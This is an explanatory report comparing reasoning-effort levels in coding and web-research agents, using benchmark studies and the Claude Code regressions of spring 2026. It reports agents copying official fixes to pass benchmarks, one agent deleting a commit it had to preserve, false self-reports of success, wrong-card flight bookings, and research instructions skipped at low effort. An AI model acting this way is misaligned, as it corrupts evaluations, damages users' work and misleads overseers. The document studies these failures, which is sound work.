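In one case, Sol with reasoning off fixed a faulty validator in a library catalogue in 15 calls for $0.19, using only the issue and the code. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the whole project history, found the official fix and overwrote its own file with the official version. It then ran that commit's tests and confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. These extra steps lengthened the run to 27 calls, and it cost $1.00. Both runs passed.

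Sun and colleagues then built a sealed version of the benchmark, which removes the project's history and blocks network access except to approved software package sources. Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of the tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the block stopped it.

The method of sealing came from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis for the code-editor company Cursor. Jain had a model examine 731 runs of Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the official fix. Opus 4.8 found the fix more often on the public web than in the project's history. Jain also noticed that models attempted more lookups when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Persistence may also explain the effect of effort, since an agent that keeps working after it has a plausible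 fix has more time to look for the official one.

### Is a lookup overreach?

When a user wants a bug fixed, finding the official fix is ordinary research, and rewriting a patch the project has already published would waste time. Jain accepts that broad access can be a legitimate part of a task and objects only when it changes what a score means. Reading also changes nothing in the project, so most of these lookups are better described as wide exploration than as overreach.

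Benchmark designers want the agent to work out the fix itself, but they may not tell it so. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of telling it, using three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. With network access and an ordinary prompt that neither allowed nor forbade outside solutions, the models tried to use one in 61–90% of runs. Adding an instruction to solve the task independently, within the supplied project, reduced this to 10–14%.

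Ludwig and colleagues sensibly let an agent read the version it starts from and all earlier history, but not later commits or code downloaded from the original project. Once a user has stated such a limit, a lookup that breaks it is overreach. The study didn't vary effort, so it doesn't show whether models at high effort would obey these rules less often.

Copying can cause overreach even where reading is harmless. If the official commit also tidied the file or added a feature, an agent that copies the whole file makes those changes too. Copying would also make a comparison of edit sizes unreliable. At xhigh, Sol had seen the human developers' fix on three-quarters of the tasks, so the size of its edits could partly reflect how those developers work.

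### How lookups inflate the benefit of effort

Sealing the benchmark removed much of the apparent benefit of higher effort. The table shows the percentage of the 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest reasoning levels, excluding runs with reasoning off.

| Model | Levels | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Sealed, lowest | Sealed, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
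| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, xhigh | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low, xhigh | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, xhigh | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | low, max | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low, max | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low, max | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

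The highest effort level beat the lowest by an average of 26 percentage points in the original setup, but by only eight in the sealed one. The average at the lowest level hardly changed, while the average at the highest fell by 20 points. Sol's gain from the lowest level to the highest fell from 16 points to zero.

The seal may exaggerate the loss somewhat. An agent that keeps trying blocked lookups wastes part of its run, and the seal may also block documentation that the agent could legitimately have used. The benchmark also counts a correct fix as a failure if the run costs more than $5, which is more likely at high effort. With 44 tasks, each percentage is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way.

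*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites an audit in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If a task's tests require a detail missing from the issue, an agent that copies the official fix will pass, but one that writes its own reasonable fix may not. Broken tasks could therefore make lookups seem even more valuable.

Jain's figures show a larger benefit from higher effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's score rose from 79.5% at low effort to 91.2% at max with open access, and from 74.4% to 82.0% in a sealed setup. The sealed gain was about two-thirds as large, and the sealed score rose with each increase in effort. GPT-5.5 gained much less. Between medium and xhigh, its score rose by 2.5 points with open access and by 0.2 when sealed.

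### More checking, and what it misses

Apart from lookups, self-checking was the behaviour that changed the most. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label what agents were doing in 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 sealed SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They then counted each time an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed that a result matched what it expected.

On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, whether they passed the task at both levels or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 added the most checks on tasks it passed at both levels, where its average rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5.

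A check helps only if it tests the right thing. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, Sol reported at its highest effort level that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer did not meet it under the benchmark's own test. Sol's low-effort answer passed.

GLM-5.2 made a more serious mistake at max effort in a task that involved cleaning up a code repository. It checked more than it did at its lower effort level, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that it had to preserve. The lower-effort run passed. People worry about this kind of broad, hard-to-reverse change at high effort, and an agent that reviews its changes line by line may not notice a missing commit. But this is one run of one model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen at either level.

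Weinberger and Hozez had a language model rate the amount of redundant checking in agents' runs on 24 small coding tasks. Runs with none made a median of six tool calls, while those with the most made 15 and cost 18 times as much, without succeeding more often. In the worst case, an agent reran a passing set of tests six times. The runs also differed in other ways, so these figures don't show how much the checks alone cost.

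The same study also varied the wording of the request while keeping the effort level fixed. Requests that demanded great certainty led agents to run more checks after the tests had already passed, but only requests that expanded the scope consistently led to larger code changes. A user can therefore prompt an agent to check more without expanding its edits.

### Tasks gained and lost

Agents often fail some tasks at a higher effort level that they solved at a lower one. When Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of the 89. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest levels.

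Losses like these can occur by chance, so they don't show that more effort does harm. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of the 89 tasks, never solves nine, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. If it attempts all 89 twice at the same effort level, on average it will fail five tasks on the second attempt that it solved on the first, and solve five that it had failed. Sol's eight losses and five gains are well within what chance could produce.

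The four runs per level on DeepSWE allow a stricter test, which counts a task as lost only if the agent solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher. Agents still lost some tasks by this test. Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But Sun and colleagues found that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort makes an agent worse at particular tasks.

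Some models may still do worse overall at higher effort on some kinds of work. *Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at xhigh. The OpenAI agents did worse at medium effort than at their starting level, but did best at the highest level.

### Starting low and trying again

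If nobody can tell in advance which tasks need high effort, an agent can start low and raise the effort only after a failure. Sun and colleagues tested this by combining their recorded runs. The agent makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level and, if the benchmark's check rejects the result, starts over at the highest.

Compared with always using xhigh, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced its cost by 17%. (These rates cover a slightly different set of runs from the totals above.) Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30%. But four of the eight models cost more this way, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more. On the sealed SWE-Bench Pro tasks, seven of the eight models cost less.

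The comparison favors starting low because that method gives the agent two attempts instead of one. A task counts as solved if either recorded run solved it, so starting low can never solve fewer tasks than the top level alone. Sun and colleagues therefore used the DeepSWE runs to compare starting low with two attempts at the same level. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task.

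| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

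This is also some of the best evidence that higher effort improves success. For every model, two attempts at the highest effort level beat two at the lowest, by between nine and 68 points. Lookups probably explain little of that gain, because DeepSWE's tasks are original and shortcuts contributed to success in fewer than 8% of runs when Ludwig and colleagues tested their three models on it.

For Sol, starting at low effort gets most of the benefit for much less money. For Luna, two low-effort attempts cost only three cents per task, but they solve so few tasks that each success costs about $1.04, compared with $0.60 when both attempts use xhigh. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search, found something similar for Claude Sonnet 5 in one of its conditions. Low effort used 13,274 tokens per solved task, more than medium or high, because the count includes tokens spent on failures.

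Starting at low effort works only if the user has a reliable check and can undo the first attempt. A benchmark provides both, but someone asking for a clearer report layout may have no automatic check, and restarting the agent doesn't restore a deleted file. Letting the model choose the effort level isn't yet a good substitute for a check. When Sun and colleagues had models choose their own level from the task description, the models didn't consistently do better than with a random level.

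An instruction to do less can also cause failures. Weinberger and Hozez prompted agents to make the smallest sufficient change and told them when to stop. This did no harm on well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous one, the agents stopped before reading a file that contained the requirements, and three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt.

### Ninety builds of one application

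A study of a single program makes a much stronger case for high effort. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same program 90 times from one detailed specification. The program was a shared board where a team can post, move and discuss notes. A person tested each build against 14 criteria, such as whether it installed, whether notes moved properly and whether data survived a restart.

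The main comparison covers 36 builds by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. At high effort, five of 18 builds met every criterion on the first try, compared with 16 of 18 at xhigh. Corrective prompts fell from 16 to three, while the median cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the setup.

The agent achieved this without writing more code. In the basic setup, the median build added 2,200 lines at high effort and 2,150 at xhigh, with almost the same number of output tokens. When Mehta added a long prompt asking for a polished design, the median was 3,011 lines at high and 3,878 at xhigh. That difference could be chance, since each group had only six builds. But at both levels, the design prompt increased the amount of code more than the extra effort did in the basic setup.

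Mehta didn't assign the conditions at random, and one person did the functional grading. The headline comparison also leaves out 12 builds, made several weeks later, that used a shorter design prompt. In that group, only one of six builds was perfect at each level, so extra effort made no difference. With those builds included, six of 24 were perfect at high and 17 of 24 at xhigh, still a large improvement.

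Mehta's findings and those of Sun and colleagues can both be right because they cover different situations. Sun and colleagues found that extra effort was wasted on tasks the model also solved at low effort, where more effort couldn't have helped. Mehta looked at Opus 4.7, which usually got something wrong at high effort and so had plenty of room to improve.

Mehta's measure also magnifies small improvements, because a single fault stops a build from counting as perfect. The 18 builds at each level had 14 criteria each, or 252 in total. Builds at high effort needed 16 corrective prompts, about one for every 16 criteria, while those at xhigh needed three, or one for every 84. That modest gain in reliability on each criterion was enough to raise the share of perfect builds from 28% to 89%.

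The faults also differed. Most faults in Mehta's high-effort builds were failures to install or start, which an agent can foresee or discover by running the program. Sol's mistake in the DNA task was harder to catch because the answer had passed Sol's own check.

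## Measurements of browsing and research agents

Agents that research questions on the web also tend to search more at higher effort, and the effect can be much larger than in coding. In the clearest experiment, a small open model made about two searches per question at low effort and 24 at high. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 35%, though most of that gain came between low and medium effort. In other tests of web research, extra effort improved the answers less consistently, and few of these tests report how many searches the agent made.

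### How to measure the breadth of a search

Unless a research agent fills in forms or buys things, it has nothing to edit, so exploration is all that one can measure.

The simplest measure is the number of search calls the agent makes per question. This is a poor measure of how widely the agent explores, because ten rewordings of one query might return the same five pages, while ten different queries might return 50. Counting distinct pages solves that problem, but it gives a useless page as much weight as a useful one.

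If researchers know in advance which documents support the answer, they can calculate evidence recall, which *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) and several other papers report:

evidence recall = supporting documents that the agent's searches returned ÷ all supporting documents

If a question has six supporting documents and the agent's searches find three of them, its recall is 50%. An agent that answers after only two searches may have found what it needed or may be guessing, and low recall suggests that it is guessing.

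The number of sources an agent compares is harder to count. Citations give only a rough count because they leave out pages the agent read and rejected. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gpt-oss-120b at high effort made about 18 searches per question, each returning five results, and cited about four documents.

### Search calls on a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus consists of 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. A typical question might ask for a person who matches five obscure characteristics. Human annotators marked the documents that support each answer, 6.1 per question on average. The collection also contains many pages that look relevant but don't help.

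A fixed collection makes it easier to isolate the effect of effort because the same query always returns the same results. On the live web, pages and search rankings change, so two runs a month apart may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. A fixed collection also lets researchers calculate recall, which they can't do on the live web because nobody could list every useful page.

Chen and colleagues ran both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss at three effort levels. The agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result.

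| Model | Effort | Searches per question | Evidence recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low | 2.2 | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 9.6 | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 18.4 | 52.6% | 42.9% |

Searches increased much faster than the evidence they found. Between medium and high effort, the smaller model made 75% more searches, but its recall rose by only eight points. Each question had about six supporting documents, so the ten extra searches found roughly half a document more. The rest of the results were repeats or pages that didn't support the answer.

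A poor search tool can also increase the number of searches. The figures above come from a tool that matches queries to documents by meaning. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, the smaller model made 27 searches per question at high effort and got 21.1% right. It answered more questions correctly at medium effort with the better tool, using half as many searches.

These results don't show how effort affects the number of pages an agent opens, because the agents had no tool for opening a full document. Chen and colleagues gave such a tool to GPT-4.1, a model without a reasoning mode. It opened 1.85 documents per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

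*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the effort test with gpt-oss-20b and got similar results, with 2.1 searches at low effort, 13.2 at medium and 26.3 at high. The study then made the evidence harder to find by translating most of the supporting documents so that the set spanned 12 languages.

When the evidence was translated, the model's recall at low effort fell by about half, but it still made only two searches. At high effort, it made about 29, slightly more than with the original documents. The low-effort agent therefore seems to stop after a couple of searches whether or not it has found the evidence, while the high-effort agent continues a little longer when the search goes badly. The extra searches didn't make up for the harder task, as accuracy at high effort was 15%, the same as at low effort with the original documents.

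Both effort tests used gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025. Lu and colleagues also ran the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which made 28.5 searches per question and got 64.7% right on the original documents, but they didn't vary its effort setting. Newer fixed document collections would allow a larger test. *CORE* (2026) uses two, one based on Wikipedia and one with 553 million documents for a version of BrowseComp-Plus.

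### Extra searches per extra correct answer

Going from medium to high effort raises gpt-oss-20b's searches per 100 of these questions from 1,364 to 2,387, and its correct answers from 29.9 to 34.6. Each extra correct answer therefore takes about 218 extra searches.

The same calculation for the other steps gives these figures for extra searches per extra correct answer:

| Experiment | Low to medium | Medium to high |
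|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, Chen and colleagues | 71 | 218 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Chen and colleagues | 59 | 164 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Lu and colleagues | 63 | 418 |

In every row, each point of accuracy gained takes several times as much extra work at the second step as at the first, but the exact amount is very uncertain. The two experiments with gpt-oss-20b used the same questions, documents and search tool, yet one experiment's figure for this step is almost double the other's. Accuracy rises by only three to five points at this step, and with 830 questions each accuracy score is uncertain by about three points either way, so a small error in the gain has a large effect on the amount of work per point.

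The calculation also attributes all of the improvement to the searches, though some of it may come from thinking longer about the results, which agents also do at higher effort.

### FutureSearch's web research tests

FutureSearch, a company that builds and sells research agents, tested five models on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or verifying a fact. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reported results for four of them, and *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026) added Claude Sonnet 4.6.

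| Model | Score, low | Score, high | Cost per task, low to high | Time per task, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 | 73 to 183 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 to $0.46 | 130 to 262 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 | 159 to 140 s |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 | 230 to 217 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 | 96 to 182 s |

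Mühlbacher is too confident in concluding that higher effort helps the Claude 4.6 models, makes no difference to Opus 4.5, and hurts GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The posts give no margins of error, and if each task were scored right or wrong, a score near 50% on 150 tasks would be uncertain by about eight points either way. Running the same tasks at both levels makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a two-point difference could easily be chance, and even Sonnet 4.6's gain of 4.5 points is not conclusive. The increase in cost at higher effort is much clearer.

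Mühlbacher suggests that models at high effort second-guess good findings and chase marginal sources. That would mean wider exploration with worse results, but the posts don't report how many searches the agents made or how many pages they opened. Run time isn't a good substitute, because FutureSearch estimates it from the number of steps and their average length. A longer run could have more steps or slower ones.

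The results may be consistent with BrowseComp-Plus. The gpt-oss models had a lot to gain from higher effort because they hardly searched at low effort. GPT-5 took almost four minutes per task at that setting, so it was probably already doing a fair amount of research.

FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It says it chooses default configurations for accuracy per dollar and per second, and Mühlbacher recommends the lowest effort level that is accurate enough. The advice may be good, but it also supports how the company sells its product.

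### Low effort and the system prompt

A third post, Mühlbacher's *Caution* (2026), describes an agent that did less research than its instructions required. FutureSearch's system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to reason thoroughly and explained when and how to research on the web. At low effort, the model seemed to ignore these instructions. Medium was the lowest effort setting at which it followed the research instructions.

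Mühlbacher says that the effort setting on Claude 4.6 also controls how many tool calls the model makes and how thoroughly it cross-references its findings, which fits Anthropic's description of the setting. He doesn't give counts of tool calls or cross-checks at any effort level, or say how often the model failed to follow instructions. His observation comes from the agents' trajectories, which FutureSearch reads using Claude Code running Opus 4.6.

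The failure is also less surprising than "ignored the system prompt" suggests, because the prompt called for thorough work while the effort setting called for economy. At low effort, the model followed the setting. This doesn't show that the model would be more likely to ignore an instruction such as "don't place an order", which takes no extra work to follow. But it does mean users can't rely on the prompt alone to get thorough research at low effort.

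Mühlbacher contrasts this with OpenAI's and Google's settings, which he says mainly cap thinking. He overstates the contrast for OpenAI. Its guide to GPT-5 says that effort also affects how readily the model calls tools, and gpt-oss-20b made almost 13 times as many searches at high effort as at low. Mühlbacher himself suggests that GPT-5 pursues marginal sources at high effort, which would also require the setting to affect more than thinking. Gemini 3 Flash cost almost three times as much at high effort, but that could reflect longer thinking, more searches, or both.

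### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A widely repeated 2025 result is that higher effort makes agents less accurate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web tasks, coding, scientific research and customer service. It also compared reasoning off with high reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and low with high reasoning for OpenAI's o4-mini.

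The higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result by counting ties as losses. The count is also close to an even split. If effort had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, 21 or more would go against higher effort about one time in five. Kapoor and colleagues ran most configurations only once because of the cost.

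Three of the nine benchmarks involve the web. GAIA combines web search with reasoning, AssistantBench consists of errands that take several steps, and Online Mind2Web requires agents to operate live websites, for example by applying a shop's filters. The total of 21 covers all nine benchmarks, so it isn't specific to browsing.

Some features of the web tests could also hide a benefit from effort. In the AssistantBench logs, the browser agent has a limit of 20 steps, and higher effort can't extend a search past that limit. One agent was looking for the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island within certain dates. It reached its last step without confirming the sale date of its best candidate, and gave up.

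Agents on AssistantBench are also told not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information. If higher effort makes an agent more cautious, its score there could fall even if its research improves.

The study has better evidence about checking. Agents that took explicit steps to verify a result, such as comparing search results or writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. These are correlations from three benchmarks, and they may arise partly because easy tasks leave an agent more room to check its work.

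Kapoor and colleagues also found serious overreach, including agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Two web agents with the same score can therefore do very different amounts of harm. The study didn't compare how often agents overreached at different effort levels.

### What newer results show

The models in those 36 comparisons were released between February and August 2025, and "high" for the Claude models meant a budget of only 4,096 thinking tokens. High effort has done better in newer tests. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tests how well agents work with others, high effort raised the overall scores of five out of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points compared with the default. In one condition of *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task in 55% of episodes at its lowest effort level and in 100% at its highest,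 with almost no change in token use.

The sixth model in the teamwork test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 3.7 points lower at high effort than at the default, and it also explored less. Some tasks include a problem in the agents' shared workspace that is nobody's responsibility, to test whether the agent notices it and speaks up. On the tasks of this kind that the model could solve alone at both settings, it made 89 tool calls per run at the default and 54 at high effort, although it wrote 26% more tokens at high effort. It passed 52% of these runs at the default and 27% at high effort.

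The paper attributes this to the model concentrating on its assigned task at high effort and reading less of the workspace. This is the clearest case so far of higher effort narrowing an agent's exploration, and it resembles the tendency to think instead of act that Cuadron and colleagues warned about. It also complicates the idea that a high-effort agent will find more things to change, since an agent that never opens the file with the second problem won't try to fix it.

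### From web research to code

The search experiments support the finding from coding agents that exploration usually grows with effort. They also suggest that the first increase in effort is often the most valuable, at least for a model that stops very early at its lowest level. But the size of the effect probably differs between search and coding. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code explored 1.9 times as much at xhigh effort as at low effort, a far smaller increase than the one in searches by gpt-oss. This may be partly because a research model can answer from memory after one search or none, while a coding agent has to read some of the code before changing it.

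Coding and research agents also stop for different reasons. A coding agent can often run tests to check whether its fix works. A research agent rarely has an equivalent, so it relies more on its own judgement to decide when to stop, and the effort setting may influence that decision more. Zeng and colleagues found a gap between software and customer-service runs, which is another reason for caution.

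None of these studies can show whether a coding agent makes larger or unrequested edits at higher effort. A research agent can read 50 irrelevant pages and still give a short, correct answer that includes nothing from them, but a coding agent might edit the extra files it reads.

The coding experiments did not show how much of Opus 4.8's extra exploration at xhigh reached useful new files. The method behind BrowseComp-Plus could help answer this. Researchers could mark which files a developer needs to read for each bug, then report what share of them the agent opened and how many other files it opened.

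## Coding products that changed their effort or verbosity settings

In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code for about five weeks and later, for four days, told the model to write less. It reversed both changes after complaints about the quality of the agent's work. One user's logs show a large drop in file reads per edit over roughly the same months, but most of it came before Anthropic changed the default effort. There is less evidence on verbosity, only a small drop on one Anthropic evaluation and some accounts from companies that tuned their own products.

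### Three changes to Claude Code

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it made high effort the default. For some users, the model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed to freeze. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much less delay on most tasks. On 4 March, the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

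Users could change the level back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed at medium. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from developers that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made mistakes in complex work. Anthropic later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and says it reversed the change on 7 April. The entry for that day in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists only users with API keys, users on cloud platforms, and Team and Enterprise customers, so individual subscribers may have waited longer.

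The second change, released on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude Code normally keeps reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic believes the bug caused the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

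The third change was a verbosity instruction. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt when it released the model on 16 April. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. They also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

### Reads and edits in one user's logs

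Counts of reads and edits come from a GitHub complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD; Anthropic's account doesn't include any. Laurenzo wrote that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to 2 April. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it under the name benvanik in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files.

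The table sets the weekly figures beside the changes to Claude Code.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs start (30 January) |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort drops from high to medium (4 March) |
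| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Fault starts deleting earlier reasoning (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end (1 April) |
| 6 April | no data | Default effort returns to high (7 April); Anthropic fixes the fault (10 April) |
| 13 April | no data | Verbosity instruction and Opus 4.7 arrive (16 April) |
| 20 April | no data | Anthropic removes the instruction (20 April) |

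Reads per edit more than halved between the weeks of 2 and 16 February, when the default effort was still high. They fell again around the time the default was lowered, from about 3.0 in the two weeks before the change to about 2.0 in the weeks of 9 and 16 March. The lower default could explain some of the second drop, but not the first.

Other measures changed in the same direction. Between 30 January and 12 February, 6.2% of edits were to files that the agent hadn't recently read. That share rose to 24.2% in the period up to 7 March and to 33.7% from 8 to 23 March. The share of changes in which the agent wrote a whole file instead of editing part of one rose from 4.9% to 10.0%, which Vanik's analysis treats as a loss of precision. But agents also write whole files when they create new ones, so starting new projects would raise this figure.

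Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, mostly because edits made up a larger share of tool calls. That share more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.4%, while the share of reads fell by a third, from 46.5% to 31.0%. The analysis describes the lower ratio as a 70% reduction in research before changes, which overstates the drop in reading. The extra edits could have been careless changes, repeated attempts at the same fix, or new code that the user wanted.

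The early figures are also the least reliable. Claude wrote the analysis from Vanik's logs, and Vanik notes that it had deleted much of the January data. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the two-week baseline, compared with about 15,000 in the 16 days from 8 March. They also imply about 16,000 tool calls in the baseline, but the analysis counts fewer than 1,600 requests to the model for January and February together. An agent can make several tool calls per request, but an average of ten would be unusual, so some early records are probably missing.

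### Competing explanations for the drop

Vanik blames reduced thinking. Each block of thinking in the logs has a signature, a stored string whose length closely tracks the length of the thinking, so Vanik could estimate how much the model thought even after Claude Code stopped showing the text. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in the baseline to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

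Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He offered two other causes: adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and the lower default effort, which he dates to 3 March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall by late February. The lower default also had little visible effect on the estimated length of a typical thinking block, which stayed close to its earlier level, at about 600 characters from 12 March on.

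Cherny's point about the display weakens the claim that hidden thinking caused the decline, but it doesn't affect the counts of reads and edits. Vanik's logs recorded a real change in how the agent worked for this user. Anthropic admits that neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations at first reproduced the problems users reported.

The user's work had also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one codebase. By early March, Vanik was running five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, and 26% of that month's requests came from agents that other agents had started. Newer projects have less existing code to read and more to write, which would lower reads per edit at any effort level. Opus 4.6 also launched in February, and the analysis doesn't separate its results by model, so some of the baseline may come from an older model.

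The analysis also doesn't report the effort level of the sessions. If Vanik had set high effort by hand, the new default wouldn't have affected him. In the controlled runs with Opus 4.8, the agent made only a quarter fewer reads per edit at low effort than at xhigh. A single step from high to medium therefore seems unlikely to cause a drop of a third, though Opus 4.6 may be more sensitive to the effort setting.

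| Possible cause | Effects it could have | Overlap with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | Too little thought before some actions | 9 February to 1 April |
| Medium effort | Fewer reads and checks, more questions to the user | 4 March to 1 April |
| Lost reasoning | Repeated work, odd tool choices, forgotten plans | 26 March to 1 April, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Verbosity instruction | Shorter messages, possibly poorer planning | none |
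| More sessions and projects | More writing for each read | early March to 1 April |

One set of logs isn't enough to separate these causes, because several were active at once and none were randomly assigned. To isolate the effect of the effort change, Vanik would have needed to run some sessions at high effort and others at medium during the same weeks, on similar work.

Some of the behaviour in the logs fits what developers say about low effort. Vanik wrote a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and made the agent carry on. Between 8 and 25 March, it caught 40 requests for permission and 18 attempts to stop early. The analysis has no such cases from before 8 March, but Vanik added each phrase in response to an incident, so it's unclear how thoroughly anyone checked the earlier sessions.

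The fault could have contributed to the problems at the end of the period. Vanik interrupted the agent 5.9 times per thousand tool calls from 8 to 23 March and 11.4 times from then until 1 April. That rise is consistent with the model losing track of its plan. But the rate had been climbing since February, and the fault was present only in the last week.

Evidence from other products suggests that models can perform much worse when they lose their earlier reasoning. Cursor (2025) found that removing it from GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, cut performance on Cursor's internal benchmark by 30%. Cursor says the model loses subgoals, calls tools in the wrong order and works out earlier steps again. The effect varies greatly between models and tests, and OpenAI measured a drop of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. OpenAI also raised GPT-5's score on shop customer-service tasks from 73.9% to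 78.2% by switching to an interface that passes earlier reasoning back to the model.

Adaptive thinking remains a plausible cause, though Anthropic did not mention it in its published explanation. In another reply, Cherny described a different user's sessions, which had all run at high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details such as a version number, and had answered correctly on the turns where it reasoned at length. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user in the discussion said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

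### What the instruction to write less did

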